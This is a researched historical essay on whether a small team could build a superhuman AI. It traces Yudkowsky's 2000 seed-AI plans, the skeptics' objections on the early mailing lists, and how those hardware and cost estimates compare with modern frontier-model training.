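# Can a small group of developers build a superhuman AI? The early Singularity movement's dispute and what followed

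## What did the early Singularity movement propose to build, and with whom?

The early Singularity movement was a loose circle of programmers, scientists and enthusiasts who, in the years around 2000, discussed by email how people might create an intelligence greater than their own. They called that event, and the change that would follow, the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was twenty at the start of 2000, helped found a nonprofit that planned to write the necessary program itself, with a small team working in private. Several of his correspondents replied that no such team could do it.

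### Terms, lists and speakers

The group took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and by 2000 it had picked up several meanings. In *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky reposted a letter he had written to a programmers' magazine. It traced the word from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the center of a black hole, to a limit on what anyone can understand about the future. He objected to the magazine's use of the word to mean only the speed of technical change. In the dispute over small teams, the word had what he called the old definition, the creation of an intelligence greater than human. A superhuman AI in this sense surpasses people across intellectual work in general, not just at a single task such as chess.

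The idea that a small team could build a superhuman AI depended on the concept of a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a seed AI as a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes the human level. In a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization in Palo Alto, he wrote that a seed AI can understand and rewrite its own source code. On this view, the developers only have to write a program that can turn itself into a superhuman mind, which might be far less work than writing one directly, or nearly as much.

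Most of the argument took place on the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. Its members leaned libertarian and were optimistic about technology. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the list to host a debate on Vinge's idea, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and for two weeks anyone could join in. Yudkowsky wanted something more practical. In March 1999 he started a restricted list for "Singularitarians". Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), ruled out futurist debate in favor of specific efforts to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible.

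Another mailing list, SL4, received its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for Shock Level Four. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (2000) that he had devised the scale to measure which future technologies a person could contemplate calmly, such as exploring the galaxy for someone at level two. Moderators limited SL4 to advanced topics, and Yudkowsky contrasted it with a "free speech" list in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002).

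Yudkowsky had been writing about the subject since 1996, and in 1998 he published his first design for a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who had met him on the Extropians list, became his partner. Eugene Leitl, who wrote from a Munich university address, was skeptical of their approach. He expected AI to be comparatively easy once the hardware was right, provided that people bred their programs by artificial evolution instead of designing them. In *RE: Singularity?* (1999), he wrote that human-coded AI "will never become relevant". Samantha Atkins, who introduced herself in *Re: just me* (2000) as a newcomer and no relation of Brian's, came from software development and wanted to see schedules and budgets. Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer who would later receive the first bitcoin payment, suggested in the 1998 debate that new ideas might leave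 the laboratories far faster than the economy could absorb them.

### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky announced his plan on the Extropians list on the first day of 2000. The message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), predicts that open-source AI development, with code anyone may read, use and change, would start an AI industry, which would open the way to the Singularity. The full document was about 400 kilobytes long and described fourteen technical stages, with chapters on fundraising, publicity, patents and recruiting volunteers.

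The base of the structure was Aicore, a general reasoning program that outside developers would extend with "domdules", or domain modules. Each module would let the program represent the things in one field, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a purpose, and invent a design that meets a goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer who wanted cash-flow analysis would write only the module for cash flow. The core would supply planning, prediction, and any skill the program had already learned elsewhere, such as looking for anomalies. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done original work in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. He meant to write the first Aicore in the programming language Python and later versions in Flare, a new language for which he had half a megabyte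 of notes but no finished design.

Yudkowsky wanted to give the code away because he thought an open project would benefit more from good ideas than a closed one. Building an AI would require a number of fundamental inventions in programming. In a private project, each invention adds to what the same few people must write, test and debug. In an open project, a brilliant idea attracts new programmers, who do much of the testing and contribute ideas of their own.

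Yudkowsky did not want to depend only on volunteers' enthusiasm, so the plan included a commercial stage. He compared Aicore to the protocols underneath the World Wide Web, which are of little use until somebody puts up pages. Companies would supply the equivalent of the pages for ordinary business reasons. He thought that promising to replace human experts had been hazardous for earlier AI ventures, so he proposed a more mundane product, a programming aid that would find bugs and make software cheaper to write and maintain. By his figure, information technology then accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would find buyers. The product also served the larger purpose, since a program that gets better at working on source code is closer to being able to work on its own code. He hoped that companies using Aicore would contribute modules, learned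 rules of thumb and the results of a great deal of computing time to a shared pool.

As the last step, a dedicated project would write the true seed AI, which he named Elisson, and run it on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype, look after the open-source community and finance the final project. His target was 2010 because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology might destroy humanity first. He argued for an industry in large part because he doubted that a private effort could move fast enough.

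In January 2000 Yudkowsky rated the chances of a small private team very low. A true mind, he wrote, was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" at a realistic level of funding. He thought a team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and crude versions of the tools for writing them. Earlier researchers had believed otherwise, he argued, because they had planned for small projects and feeble computers and so adopted theories of the mind on which these would suffice. This diagnosis is shrewd, and anyone who develops a theory of intelligence with a small budget in mind has to answer it.

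Yudkowsky already expected the program to be enormous in late 1998, when he told Leitl that he could build a superhuman intelligence. He called it the last program that humanity would ever need to write and expected it to be "the largest and the most complex". Leitl, who put the low end of the cost at about a billion dollars, objected to the words "I could build". He said that the head of such a project would be a glorified administrator and that the result would be the work of a team. Yudkowsky replied that he should not be too sure of that. Even then, Yudkowsky expected the project to take a great deal of labor but hoped that one person's design might count for most of it. The plan of 2000 combined the same expectation and hope. Yudkowsky expected the Institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff, and he thought that this level of funding would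 probably be enough, given unlimited time. But he imagined those few people with volunteers and an industry around them.

### The reversal

He abandoned the plan within eight months. On 18 May 2000 he released a rewritten version of his design, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. In an announcement a few lines long, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and added that what he had published so far was only the beginning.

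The Institute followed in July 2000, but sources differ on the day and the founders. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, posted in 2005 under the title *Yudkowsky*, gives 22 July and names Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as the founders. The Institute's own page, which Rice quotes, gives 27 July as the day of incorporation and adds a third founder, Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. The Institute's tax form for that year gives only "July 2000". The 27th is the better date because it comes from the Institute itself and refers to a specific legal act. The organization, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, also lists three founders. In its history, MIRI describes their original goal as faster progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It now calls for a stop to AI development until researchers have solved the problem of aligning such systems with human values.

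The new Institute was very small for a place meant to build a mind. On 2 August 2000, in *Research Fellowship rules?*, Yudkowsky asked the list what paperwork a fellowship would require, since several people had advised him to avoid having employees. He said a coding project with more than one programmer was still some way off. The fellowship was his own. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, written when he had to look for new support in 2002, gave the earlier terms as $24,000 a year and free living space on the Atkinses' property.

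Rice dates the formal retreat from the January plan to 1 September 2000. In a note at the head of the document, Yudkowsky told readers that much of it was now obsolete. He said that the AI industry might prove unnecessary and that the Institute did not intend to develop its program as open source. Three stages would replace the original fourteen, all of them stages of one seed AI "designed by a private research team". His main reason was that he now understood seed AI better and thought building it might take fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the old plan in reserve in case the problem turned out to be harder.

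Yudkowsky was less guarded on the mailing lists. Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether the Institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to practice a belief system. "Neither," he answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins, signing as the Institute's director, quoted the reply with approval in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* (2000) and left conferences and the study of the subject to another group. The following January, a list member asked Yudkowsky why his expected date had moved so much closer. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he answered that the main reason was a change in how he thought the seed AI would be built. He had once pictured the whole human race joining its computers together to build it, but had since worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cheap parallel computer made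 by connecting ordinary PCs. He had also sharply reduced his estimate of the computing power needed.

Samantha Atkins immediately asked for the development, funding and staffing plans. Yudkowsky replied on 18 January that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. Under his plan, the Institute would first obtain tax-exempt status. Then the design had to become detailed enough for very intelligent engineers to start work on it. After that, the Institute would raise money, find such engineers and begin. The tax exemption arrived in April 2001. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly.

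The reversal rested on a design document. In January 2001 Yudkowsky still spoke of getting closer to the "first line of code", so he had no program to support his view that a mind was simpler than he had supposed a year earlier. The new estimate could still have been right, because a better design can greatly reduce the labor a program needs. But the only evidence for the reduction was the design itself, which hardly anyone could check. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), Yudkowsky regretted that few people had shown they understood the document and that nobody had extended it. His own January diagnosis of earlier AI now applied to him too, since he had a small organization and a theory that a small organization would be enough.

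### The claim and the objection

At the end of September 2000, list members argued angrily about the use of force against AI projects in a thread titled *Eugene's nuclear threat*. Yudkowsky summed up his position there: "One group creates one mind; one mind creates the Singularity." He presented this as a consequence of how technology and intelligence work, which no policy could change. Creating the first such mind would be a single engineering decision, made once, and he concluded that people should trust the engineer who made it rather than bring in votes, laws or weapons.

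The line combines two claims, that one group can build the AI and that the AI will then improve so quickly that it outruns the rest of the world. Later writers call this second event a local takeoff. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. A small team might build a seed AI that improves slowly while dozens of rivals catch up. Or a takeoff might be possible, but only from a program so large that it takes a whole industry to write.

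The skeptics disputed both halves of the proposal. Against the first, they argued that a small closed team (a handful to a few dozen developers who keep their code and results private) would have too few resources, too little data for its AI, and too narrow a range of expertise. This argument is drawn from several posts, and part of it comes from Yudkowsky's own abandoned plan.

Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky that both the budget and the team would have to be larger than he thought. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), Yudkowsky replied only that the most important job in the world would have no trouble attracting people. Two days later, in the same thread, Leitl argued that even the project Franklin Wayne Poley wanted, a ten-year effort on the scale of the moon landings costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, would fail. He said that no single site would have enough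 computing power by 2010 to run anything serious, that connections between distant sites would be too slow to make up the difference, and that hardware bought early would be out of date within months. Half an hour later, he added that he doubted an ordinary PC could match more than a primitive insect.

Leitl argued that the time was not yet ripe for anybody, large or small, to build AI. If a moon-landing budget could not buy a superhuman AI by 2010, a nonprofit with one research fellow certainly could not. But he also said that extra resources make some projects finish later, and a person could agree with him and still expect a small team to succeed once computers were fast and cheap enough.

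The shortage of data is clearest in the January plan. Yudkowsky had separated an AI's architecture from its content, the knowledge and skill it works with, and he wanted the content "distributed across the shoulders of a planet". When he gave up the industry, he also gave up those worldwide contributors. A private team would have to supply the content by hand or write a program that could acquire it on its own.

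Leitl argued that some projects need results from many fields at once, and that those fields have to mature at their own pace. He did not expect neuroscience, for example, to deliver the right model of the brain in time. He also thought the scarcest resource would be people who knew what they were doing, and that nobody could train them fast enough. Samantha Atkins asked why Yudkowsky thought his group was good enough to see every problem without outsiders reviewing the code. He had given up open source partly as a precaution against what others might do with the unfinished stages, but Atkins saw the secrecy as a source of error.

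Samantha Atkins asked who would build the AI first, as well as whether it could be built. When Yudkowsky wrote that one group would create one mind, she replied in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000) that many teams would try, and asked why one with good intentions should succeed before one with bad or mixed intentions. A week earlier, she had asked how his faith in a "small huddle" of bright people differed from the old boast that my nerds are smarter than your nerds. Yudkowsky told her that she was asking the wrong question: "The question is whether we can win." But winning requires both the ability to build the AI and the speed to do it before everyone else, and a team might have one without the other. She had also asked what right he had to keep technology behind closed doors when it could do so much good outside. He explained why he had turned away from open source and preferred secrecy,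 but not what entitled him to it.

Whether a small team can build a superhuman AI, whether it would be first, and whether it has the right to decide the future for everyone else are separate questions. A team might be able to build one but lose the race to a government laboratory, or it might come first and still have no right to make that decision. Judging the team arrogant or well-intentioned also doesn't show whether its program would work. The question of ability comes first because the other two matter in practice only if the team can build the AI.

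## Could a small team pay for the work and the computers?

A team that writes a seed AI has to pay its programmers and find a computer fast enough to run it. Yudkowsky estimated the cost of the programmers in January 2000, when he still counted on an industry to help him. He estimated the computing power needed a year later, after he had stopped counting on one.

### Two programmers for three years

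In his plan, Yudkowsky guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to start and should have $300,000 available to survive for at least three years. The money would support two developers, one working on the Flare language and Yudkowsky himself on the first Aicore. That comes to roughly $50,000 per developer per year, with nothing for equipment. He could also launch the effort with around $30,000 and hope that a donor or a foundation took an interest. If there was no money, at least three people he knew of might volunteer part-time, and he expected to become a part-time volunteer himself before long.

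He wrote that the Singularity was "not something that's likely to happen with only two full-time programmers". The $300,000 would pay for an organization that could attract more money, at first from foundations and later, he hoped, from Silicon Valley millionaires. He disapproved of shoestring operations, meaning plans that rely on willpower to make up for missing resources, and he thought a group that could really build a mind would probably not be one.

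Yudkowsky thought a couple of dozen staff would be enough, given unlimited time. As a rough guess, at $50,000 each they would cost about $1.2 million a year, or $12 million over the ten years to his target date. Renting supercomputers for the final program would add to this, and he expected that to need large-scale funding. He also repeated a quip by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that success would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects might be enough, together with one thinker like Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology. Even as a joke, this is hard to reconcile with a budget of $300,000, since the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in wartime dollars.

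By September 2000 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to cost less, from start to finish, than a typical major corporation's Y2K projects, which repaired programs that stored the year as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. He was replying to Samantha Atkins, who had called the seed AI the greatest project in human history. He added that the lower cost was just as well, since he did not think he would get the largest budget in human history.

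Atkins answered that by "greatest" she had meant the project's importance. She mentioned her doubt about the budget and the size of the team in a parenthesis and gave no figure of her own. She pressed harder on where the resources would come from. Yudkowsky believed that he needed to convince only a small number of people, most of whom would understand the idea immediately. Atkins thought this was dangerously immature, because he depended entirely on other people and their resources to start the project.

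The Y2K comparison allows a much wider range of costs than it seems to. The largest American companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem, about a thousand times the $300,000 in the plan. The project could therefore cost more than Yudkowsky thought, as Atkins argued, and still cost less than a big bank's Y2K repairs. The comparison did rule out spending on the scale of the moon landings, but it came with no cost breakdown, and the cost depended heavily on the computers.

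### From the whole planet to a cluster of PCs

Yudkowsky's movement at first planned to use a huge amount of hardware. In *The next 100 months*, a timeline from late 1999, the Singularity Institute runs its AI on all the spare processing time on the planet, which computer owners donate to a charity one day a month. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 called for rented supercomputers instead, because he had decided that a program spread over the internet could go wrong in too many ways and would be a tempting target for regulators. A year later he planned to use only a Beowulf cluster.

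Yudkowsky explained the last reduction in an exchange with Samantha Atkins in January 2001. He wrote that neurons run at about 200 hertz, or 200 steps a second, so anything the brain does in one second can take at most 200 steps in a row. A computer chip of the time took about a billion. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before. The brain has no time for a long series of steps, so it has to use a vast number of neurons at once to finish in a few. He gave the example of a spreadsheet, which one ordinary processor runs easily but which would need a massive amount of parallel hardware at 200 hertz. He concluded that the brain uses its parallel power mainly to make up for slow parts, and that a machine with fast parts could do without most of it.

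Yudkowsky's earlier estimate for human-equivalent computing was 10¹⁷ operations per second, which equals 100 billion neurons times 5,000 connections each times 200 firings a second. He now lowered it by "three or four orders of magnitude" (a factor of 1,000 or 10,000), to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second.

In early 2001 a fast desktop PC ran at about one gigahertz and performed roughly 10⁹ operations per second. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2000, IBM's ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 4.9 × 10¹² operations per second on the list's standard test. The table compares these speeds, and that of a modern AI chip, with Yudkowsky's estimate. The comparison leaves out the time that networked machines lose waiting for one another.

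| Machine | Operations per second | Number needed for 10¹³ | Number needed for 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, early 2001 | about 10⁹ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Beowulf cluster of 100 such PCs | about 10¹¹ | 100 | 1,000 |
| ASCI White, November 2000 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 2 | 20 |
| Nvidia H100 chip, 2022 | about 10¹⁵ | a hundredth | a tenth |

Even by the reduced estimate, an ordinary Beowulf cluster in 2001 was too slow to run a mind. At the low end, the team would have needed 10,000 PCs, which would cost about $10 million at $1,000 each. If computers of a given price double in speed every 18 months, a cluster that costs as much as 100 PCs reaches the low figure of 10¹³ around 2011 and the high figure of 10¹⁴ around 2016. Waiting a decade for hardware was not absurd for a project that had not yet written any code. By 2022, a single chip was ten times faster than the high figure.

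Samantha Atkins asked for a write-up, evidence and peer review. Yudkowsky told her to send the idea to a journal herself if she liked it. He said he was not making a career out of the argument, and that his only responsibility was to choose the best argument he could find and make his best guess. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but he had just relied on this guess to cut the largest item in his budget by a factor of at least a thousand.

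### How much of the brain's work is serial?

A fast clock does not by itself reduce the number of operations a task requires. A task that takes 10¹⁷ operations takes that many whether a billion slow parts share them or one fast part does them in turn. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the brain performs many operations that it could skip given time for more steps in sequence.

Some tasks have this property. Suppose a program has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. A fast serial machine looks at the middle entry, discards half of the list, and repeats the procedure, so it finds the name in about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step has to compare the name with all million entries at once, which is 50,000 times as much work. For tasks like this one, reducing the work by three or four orders of magnitude is quite realistic.

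Other tasks offer no saving. To find the edges in a picture made up of a million points, a program has to compare every point with its neighbors, and the number of comparisons is the same in series as in parallel. The early stages of vision consist largely of such work, and even a small share of it limits how far the total can fall. For the total to fall a thousandfold, such work can make up no more than 0.1 percent of the brain's operations, and for it to fall ten-thousandfold, no more than 0.01 percent. If the share is one percent, the brain's equivalent cannot fall below 10¹⁵ operations per second, and vision alone occupies far more than one percent of the human cortex.

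Yudkowsky planned to give the seed AI a "codic cortex", a sense for code that would do for programs what the visual cortex does for pictures. So even if the AI worked only on source code and didn't need vision, it would still need some of the parallel computation that vision requires, though nobody could say how much.

Other evidence supports the reduced figure better than Yudkowsky's own argument does. Neurons fire 200 times a second only in bursts, and the average in the cortex is closer to once a second, which alone lowers 10¹⁷ by a factor of about 100. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at 10¹⁴ by estimating how fast a computer must be to match the retina, then scaling up to the whole brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy and thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. His estimates from the brain's mechanisms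 ranged from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Yudkowsky's old figure and his lowest new one are at opposite ends of that range, which researchers still take seriously.

### Leitl's processor arrays

Leitl had set out a contrary view in October 2000. He was replying to the writer Damien Broderick, who had suggested that AI might depend on faster hardware, using brute force if necessary. Leitl thought there were two bottlenecks, getting hardware with enough speed and memory and finding a way to program it to act intelligently. He thought the two were connected because a machine's layout limits the kind of program that runs well on it. He proposed using existing hardware to search for a general method, and only then starting a process of self-improvement that would look for the best combination of machine and program.

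Leitl wanted to breed his programs instead of writing them, and he designed the hardware around that. The programs would be networks of cellular automata. In the simplest case, a cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which keeps updating its state according to the states of its neighbors. Such a grid divides well among many processors because each one handles a block and exchanges only the block's surface with the processors next to it. The grid can therefore grow with little loss of speed. The main limit is how quickly a processor can read and write its own memory, so Leitl preferred large arrays of digital signal processors, cheap chips for jobs such as handling sound, to a conventional Beowulf cluster.

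Leitl estimated that a thousand of these chips would fit into the space of a large PC tower, draw 2 to 5 kilowatts and hold about a gigabyte of memory, enough for a billion one-byte cells. He expected the whole grid to update about 100 times a second. He thought the chips were so cheap in volume that Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was evolving circuits to control a small robot, could have afforded 10,000 to 100,000 of them. De Garis used a custom machine instead, which Leitl considered quite puny.

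A thousand chips would thus perform about 10¹¹ cell updates per second, and 100,000 chips about 10¹³, while drawing 200 to 500 kilowatts. Each update takes a processor at least a few operations, so Leitl's largest array was in about the same range as the estimate Yudkowsky gave three months later. But Leitl did not think it was enough, and said Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" until he had hardware of this caliber and "way beyond", and used it to breed a superintelligence. For the longer term, Leitl imagined a silicon wafer with almost a billion cells, each changing state up to 100 billion times a second, if anyone could get rid of the heat.

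Yudkowsky had granted in January 2000 that hardware can sometimes substitute for insight. In case nanotechnology arrived first, he wanted to have a "brute force" seed AI ready, which would run on enormously fast computers and make up for its lack of intelligence by searching more possibilities. His precedent was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. By his figures it examined two billion moves a second to Garry Kasparov's two, which made it about a billionth as smart. (IBM's own figure was 200 million.)

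By May 2001 Yudkowsky thought hardware mattered much less than he had before. Hal Finney had pointed out that an AI might need the internet's computers to become superhuman, yet be unable to use them until it was. Yudkowsky agreed that in this case there would be no Singularity until somebody could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this was unlikely, because "the major constraint is likely to be software, not hardware". If progress was smooth, he expected the program to first become good enough to take off using the whole internet. A month or two later it could do so on the fastest supercomputer, and after another month or two on whatever machine its developers had been using. If he was right, poor hardware would delay a small team by a few months at most.

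### What frontier models have needed

Yudkowsky estimated how many operations per second a finished mind would need to run. AI developers today worry at least as much about training compute, the total number of operations needed to make a model. A team that can afford to run a model may have far too little money to train one.

Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate looks rather good for running a model. In a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, for each piece of text they produce. A model performs about two operations per parameter, or 9 × 10¹¹ operations per piece. At 50 to 100 pieces a second, one copy of the model runs at 4.5 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is inside Yudkowsky's range. The parameter count is an outsider's guess,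 and these models are not human minds. Still, the figure gives some support to his view that a modest machine could run a very capable program.

Yudkowsky's hardware estimate did not include training on the scale now used, because he expected people to design most of the mind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A machine at the top of Yudkowsky's range, with 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 160,000 years to perform that many. A child computing at the same speed for twenty years would perform only 6 × 10²², about eight thousand times fewer.

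The amount of computation used to train AI models has grown very fast. One of the earliest entries in Epoch AI's list of models since 2010 is a network from the University of Montreal that took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, about four days' work for the PC of 2001. From then on, training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, mostly because developers spent more. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at a factor of five a year, or about 10,000 in total. Developers use more chips, buy better ones and train for longer. Chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, but training runs have grown so much faster that their cost still rises by a factor of 3.5 a year. Longer runs cannot contribute much more, since Epoch AI calculates that a run of over nine months is uneconomical and expects frontier models to reach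 that limit around 2027.

Most of these figures are indirect estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, and half of the models have no estimate at all, according to Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026). The models without estimates include nearly every leading model of the past year. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them considerably fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nesov noted that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

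An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its full speed would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so 25,000 of them would need about four months. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the bill is about $140 million. Anthropic's statement about an earlier model is consistent with this estimate. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in a note that the company had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reposted the note.

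That is less than a large corporation spent on Y2K. But Yudkowsky meant total spending from start to finish, which includes salaries, experiments and failed runs. On that basis, the leading companies spend more than a large corporation spent on Y2K. For 2025, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to projections that Epoch AI cites, so it planned to spend $9.7 billion. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* breaks this total down into $4.1 billion for research and development computing and $2.7 billion for serving users, with the rest going to staff and other expenses. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent only about $0.3 billion each, which is on the scale of a Y2K project. All three companies spent more than half their money on computing, whereas the budget from 2000 went mainly to two programmers.

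Spending has risen steeply since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Much of this money pays for answering users' requests, so the totals overstate the cost of developing a model, but they show what a small team would be competing with. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At full speed it would finish 10²⁶ operations in under a day.

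### How quickly do better algorithms reduce the cost?

Yudkowsky's best defense is that better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Researchers measure this by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same result in different years. One common yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw language model compresses text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It leaves out gains from later training by trial and reward. Using measures of this kind, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

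The savings may have become larger. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected the pace to increase as AI takes over more of the research, though he still called compute an essential foundation. Nesov guessed that methods available from 2026 are worth about a threefold saving on their own. The price of using AI has fallen faster still. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of achieving a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023. But this is the price users pay for answers from a model whose training the developer has already paid for.

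If training efficiency continues to improve at the older rate and chips keep getting cheaper by 49 percent a year, a result that costs $140 million today would cost $300,000 in a little over four years. The plan's budget would pay for a 2026 frontier model around the end of 2030, but by then the leading companies would have more advanced models.

Even this may be too generous to a small team. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements in algorithms help little at small scale and much more at large scale. He gives an example with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. It might save 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A team that can pay only for small runs would then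 gain less from the same idea, and might not notice in its own experiments that the idea was good.

The supercomputer ASCI White was roughly 50 times as fast as a cluster of 100 PCs. In May 2001, Yudkowsky expected better software to close a gap like that in a month or two. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, in line with the measured rates, closing it takes almost four years. He was thinking of a program that had begun to improve itself, whereas human researchers have made most of the improvements so far. Without the acceleration from self-improvement, a team with a small cluster would be years behind a team with a supercomputer, even if both had the same software.

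## Can people write a mind by hand?

Leitl thought a mind was too complex for people to program explicitly, that is, by deciding themselves what each part of the code should do. If he was right, neither a team of six nor a team of thousands could do it, whatever their budget.

### The complexity barrier

On 6 September 2000, Leitl made this point with a joke. He imagined using "make", a Unix tool that assembles a program from its parts, to build a superintelligence, and getting an error because the tool had no rule for making one. Twelve days later, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) asked Yudkowsky how human programmers could get past the complexity barrier without evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate programs or circuits and keep those that score best. He wanted evidence that it could be done, or at least a theoretical argument.

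Leitl gave his own reasons on 30 April 2001, after a list member, Aleks Jakulin, had called for better programming languages and a shared framework to which many people could contribute. "An AI is something too complex to be written, period," Leitl answered, and then limited the claim to explicit writing by mere humans. He argued that the fastest possible hardware consists of a vast number of small parts that mostly exchange signals with their neighbors, because signals take time to travel. A program that fully uses such hardware, he said, has billions of things going on at once, and nobody can keep track of them. Jakulin had remarked that AI was too complicated for a small team working for a year or two, and Leitl replied that it had also been too complicated for thousands of teams working for decades.

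Most of the teams that failed had computers far too slow for the job, so they might have failed even with a good design. The argument about hardware rests on the assumption that a mind has to be a program with billions of simultaneous streams. Yudkowsky thought that a fast chip could do most of the computation in sequence, and people can write sequential programs.

In February 2002, on SL4, Leitl extended the objection to teams. He wrote that a programmer can handle only so much complexity, and that a group's limit is not much higher and may be lower if the group is large. Samantha Atkins replied that a good architect can get around this by dividing the system into subsystems that are each simple enough to understand, as long as the interactions between them are simple enough too. Engineers do build very large systems this way, but her condition is hard to meet for a mind if Yudkowsky's theory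 is right. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes intelligence as a system of many interdependent subsystems and compares removing one to removing the heart from a body.

In 1950, Alan Turing guessed that a program for a mind would come to about a billion binary digits, and that sixty programmers as productive as himself could write it in fifty years. At that rate, one person would need 3,000 years, and the couple of dozen staff in Yudkowsky's plan would need 125. Hall (2007) thought a billion digits was probably too low, but that the estimate of labor was not far-fetched with modern tools. Turing preferred to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. Hall reckoned that the education would take less than one percent of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

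### A mind made of modules

Leitl was attacking Yudkowsky's design of domain modules, which would represent, notice, understand and invent. The module for source code mattered most for a seed AI. To *represent* a program, it would need data structures that mirror the program's lines, variables and connections. To *notice* something, it would run small routines that attach simple facts to those structures, such as that a line follows a pointer (the address of a piece of data) without checking that it points to anything. It would *understand* the fact by connecting it to a purpose, such as keeping the program from crashing. It would *invent* by starting from that purpose and working out a code change that achieves it.

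*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained the noticing part in more detail. A person reads a program line by line, builds up an idea of what it is supposed to do, and soon loses track of what the code actually does. The codic cortex, a sense organ for code, would let the AI take in all the code at once. For example, it could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and build a picture of the line's behavior from the results. It would leave writing code and having goals to the rest of the mind, without which Yudkowsky considered a sense organ helpless.

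In January 2000, Yudkowsky planned for people to write the first version of the AI by hand. The programmer would "simply sit down and write notice-level functions", whose meanings would be obvious to a human reader. He called such an AI crystalline. It could contain knowledge that it had no way to learn itself and parts that it could not change. Later versions would drop these shortcuts one by one, until the program could learn new fields and redesign itself.

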